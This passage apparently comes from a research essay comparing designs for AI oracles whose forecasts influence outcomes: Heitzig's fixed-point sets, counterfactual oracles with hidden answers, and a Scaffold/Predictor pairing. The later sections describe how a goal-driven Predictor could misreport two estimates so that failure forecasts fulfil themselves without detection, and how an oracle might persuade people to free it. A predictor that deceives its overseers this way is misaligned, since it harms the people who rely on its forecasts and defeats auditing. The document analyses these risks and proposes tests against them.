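| 0.40 | 0.40, 0.31 |
| 0.40, 0.31 | 0.40, 0.31, 0.27, 0.23 |

The results in each row become the set in the next. The 0.27 comes from an audience that hears both 0.31 and 0.40. A larger set has all the subsets of a smaller one, so applying F to the larger set never loses a result. Knaster and Tarski proved that an operator with this property has a smallest fixed point, a set that the operator leaves unchanged and that lies inside every other such set. The oracle reports that smallest set. If nobody reacts to forecasts, every subset gives the same result, and the oracle reports a single number, as it should for an eclipse.

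For the founder, Heitzig's computation gives every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although either would come true if announced. This is because the process starts from 0.4, the chance of success if the oracle says nothing, and collects only results between 0.1 and 0.4. By Heitzig's formula, announcing this set lowers the founder's chance of success from 40% to 22%, even though the oracle chose nothing.

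The four numbers in the last row have 16 subsets, and if those gave 16 different results, the next step would have to check 65,536 subsets. Heitzig shows that the computation becomes easy if the oracle may report only an unbroken range. Under mild conditions, the range then runs from the event's chance if the oracle stays silent to the fixed point that repeated correction reaches from there. For the founder, that range is 0.10 to 0.40.

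The result therefore depends heavily on the estimated chance of success if the predictor stays silent. If it were 0.79, the range would be 0.10 to 0.79, and about 530 of a thousand founders would succeed. If it were 0.81, the range would be 0.81 to 0.90, and about 860 would succeed. Heitzig considers stopping the range at the nearest stable fixed point instead, but rejects this because the founder's chance could then fall outside the range. With a chance of 0.6 under silence, the range would be 0.6 to 0.9, but investors who took the lower end seriously would bring the founder's chance down to 0.54.

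Heitzig also offers a variant that treats all the self-fulfilling answers alike. It starts from the estimate for silence together with 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90. Announcing that range leaves the founder with a 41% chance, almost the same as silence, because it gives her investors almost no information. He calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision. The designers make it once, before they know of any founder, and the predictor has no part in it.

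The smallest set does much better with the share price from earlier, where any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 comes true. If the price is equally likely to rise or fall when the predictor says nothing, the set never grows beyond the single number 1/2, and the price doesn't drift. The smallest set doesn't affect events when the estimate for silence is self-fulfilling, but it can change them a lot when that estimate isn't.

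Giving a wide range also leaves the choice to readers. Investors who hear "0.10 to 0.90" still have to decide whether to invest, and if they all settle on 0.9, the founder will probably succeed. It may be better for people to make that choice than for a machine. But investors rarely agree on a number together, so the outcome may depend on whoever influences them, perhaps a newspaper or a competitor.

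Heitzig suggests his rule could break ties for the Scaffold, though he notes that the Scaffold releases one output while his oracle reports a set. He thinks sets could also help the Guardrail. If the Predictor gave a range for the risk of harm, the Guardrail could use the upper end and refer unclear cases to someone else.

### Questions that assume nobody reads the answer

An older design removes the predictor's reason to care about its influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about the oracle. It is extremely capable, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to set it free, and it would rather be free than anything else. As in the scheme that Dai later described, a machine hides a random few answers and scores only those. They call this an erasure. The rest of the time, the oracle gets zero and shuts down before anyone reads what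 it wrote. Its reward is

R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper score for the answer o and the outcome F. A persuasive answer earns nothing, because whenever people read it the reward is already zero. The oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, represent this design as a causal diagram. The oracle's answer still affects the real world, but the oracle's reward comes from a second copy of the world in which no one read the answer. This removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

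Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read the forecast, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 when people read a forecast of 6. The only self-fulfilling forecast for that company was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts that nobody read, but not on those that people read, which by the formula were always 23% below the actual profit.

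Heitzig objected that the person asking will read the reply, so the forecast describes a situation she isn't in. This matters if she wants to know what the company will earn, but less if she wants a warning. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, argues that risk forecasts should make themselves false by prompting people to prevent the harm. In the hospital, if patients without a forecast get no extra care, this kind of oracle would announce a 90% risk of death. That warning would prompt the hospital to provide the care, and only 20% of the patients would die, 70 points fewer than forecast.

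The design works only if some answers really stay hidden and somebody finds out what happened afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that doctors must test a medical treatment even when the forecast about whether it works is hidden. They also warn against asking a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden. If two oracles' answers were hidden at different times, each oracle would learn from founders who had heard the other's forecast. Both forecasts would then drift from 0.4 to 0.1, as under ordinary retraining. Hiding both answers on the same occasions would prevent this.

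In Holtman's own version, people always see the oracle's answer, but the oracle plans that answer for an imagined world in which they always see a blank screen. The training record therefore doesn't show how people behave when the screen is blank. He suggests learning this from occasions when people asked about something else and received an answer that told them nothing about the present question.

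### If the predictor has no goals, and if it does

The designs have very different effects on a thousand of Heitzig's founders:

| Design | What the founders hear | How many succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No oracle | nothing | 400 |
| Scaffold, told to avoid business failures | 0.9 | 900 |
| Scaffold, told to avoid a harm that successful startups cause | 0.1 | 100 |
| Smallest set | 0.10 to 0.26 and scattered points up to 0.40 | about 220 |
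| Even-handed set | 0.10 to 0.90 | about 410 |
| Question about an unread answer | 0.4 | about 310 |

(The last row assumes that investors react to 0.4 as they would to any other forecast, even if they know it describes a world in which they never heard it.)

Even if the deflationary replies are right, and the Predictor has no lasting objective and no drive to gather resources, the choice of rule still makes a difference of 800 founders. The Scaffold's audited criteria are most useful in this case, because the system does not work against the auditors, and they can correct a bad rule by rewriting it. Heitzig's set would not be needed to guard against a system that learns to exploit its own discretion, but it would still show people that the outcome depends partly on what they believe, which they could not see from a single number. Hiding some answers would also still be useful, because the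 drift under ordinary retraining does not require the system to have a goal.

Suppose the replies are wrong and the Predictor has come to prefer a world in which startups fail. The Scaffold relies on the Predictor to estimate what each announcement would do. The Predictor could report that announcing 0.9 would give the founder a 0.7 chance and that announcing 0.8 would give her a 0.6 chance. The Scaffold would then find only one self-fulfilling number, 0.1, and announce it. That forecast would come true, and no outcome would contradict the false estimates because no founder would have heard 0.9 or 0.8. Heitzig lists a version of this problem among his open questions, because outcomes only show how people reacted to the report the oracle made. The smallest set doesn't use those two estimates, but a Predictor could change that set by misreporting the founder's chance under silence, as the difference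 between 0.79 and 0.81 showed.

Bengio and colleagues would reply that their training is very unlikely to produce such a Predictor. But their bound on dangerous Predictors assumes that harm requires a great many errors that fit together. Here, two false estimates, repeated for each founder, are enough to cause harm.

The unread-answer design holds up well if the predictor only wants a good score. Hudson and Treutlein warn that a predictor trying to make the world more predictable can be dangerous even if it never reaches a self-fulfilling forecast, and this design removes its reason to try. The design gives much less protection against a predictor that wants something else. If the machine hides one answer in a hundred, a predictor that announces 0.1 instead of 0.4 loses an average of only 0.0009 in Brier score, which is a small loss if it wants startups to fail. Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument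 covers only a predictor that maximises the reward they give it. Their other design, which limits the predictor to a short list of safe answers, would make hidden messages harder to send. But they say it is worst suited to questions where naming an outcome is enough to make it likely, and the founder's question is close to being one of these.

Developers could test the Predictor's estimates by picking a hundred founders at random and announcing 0.9 to each, whatever the Scaffold recommends. About 70 would succeed if the Predictor's estimate of 0.7 were right, and about 90 if Heitzig's function were right, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Nobody outside would see the Predictor's estimate, so it could not affect the result. Developers could add these outcomes to the dataset for a later Predictor. But read literally, Bengio and colleagues' ban on comparing saved versions by their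 errors after release would stop developers from using the result to switch to a more accurate saved version. An exception would be reasonable when the announcements are random, because no version of the Predictor could reduce its measured error by changing what the founders hear.
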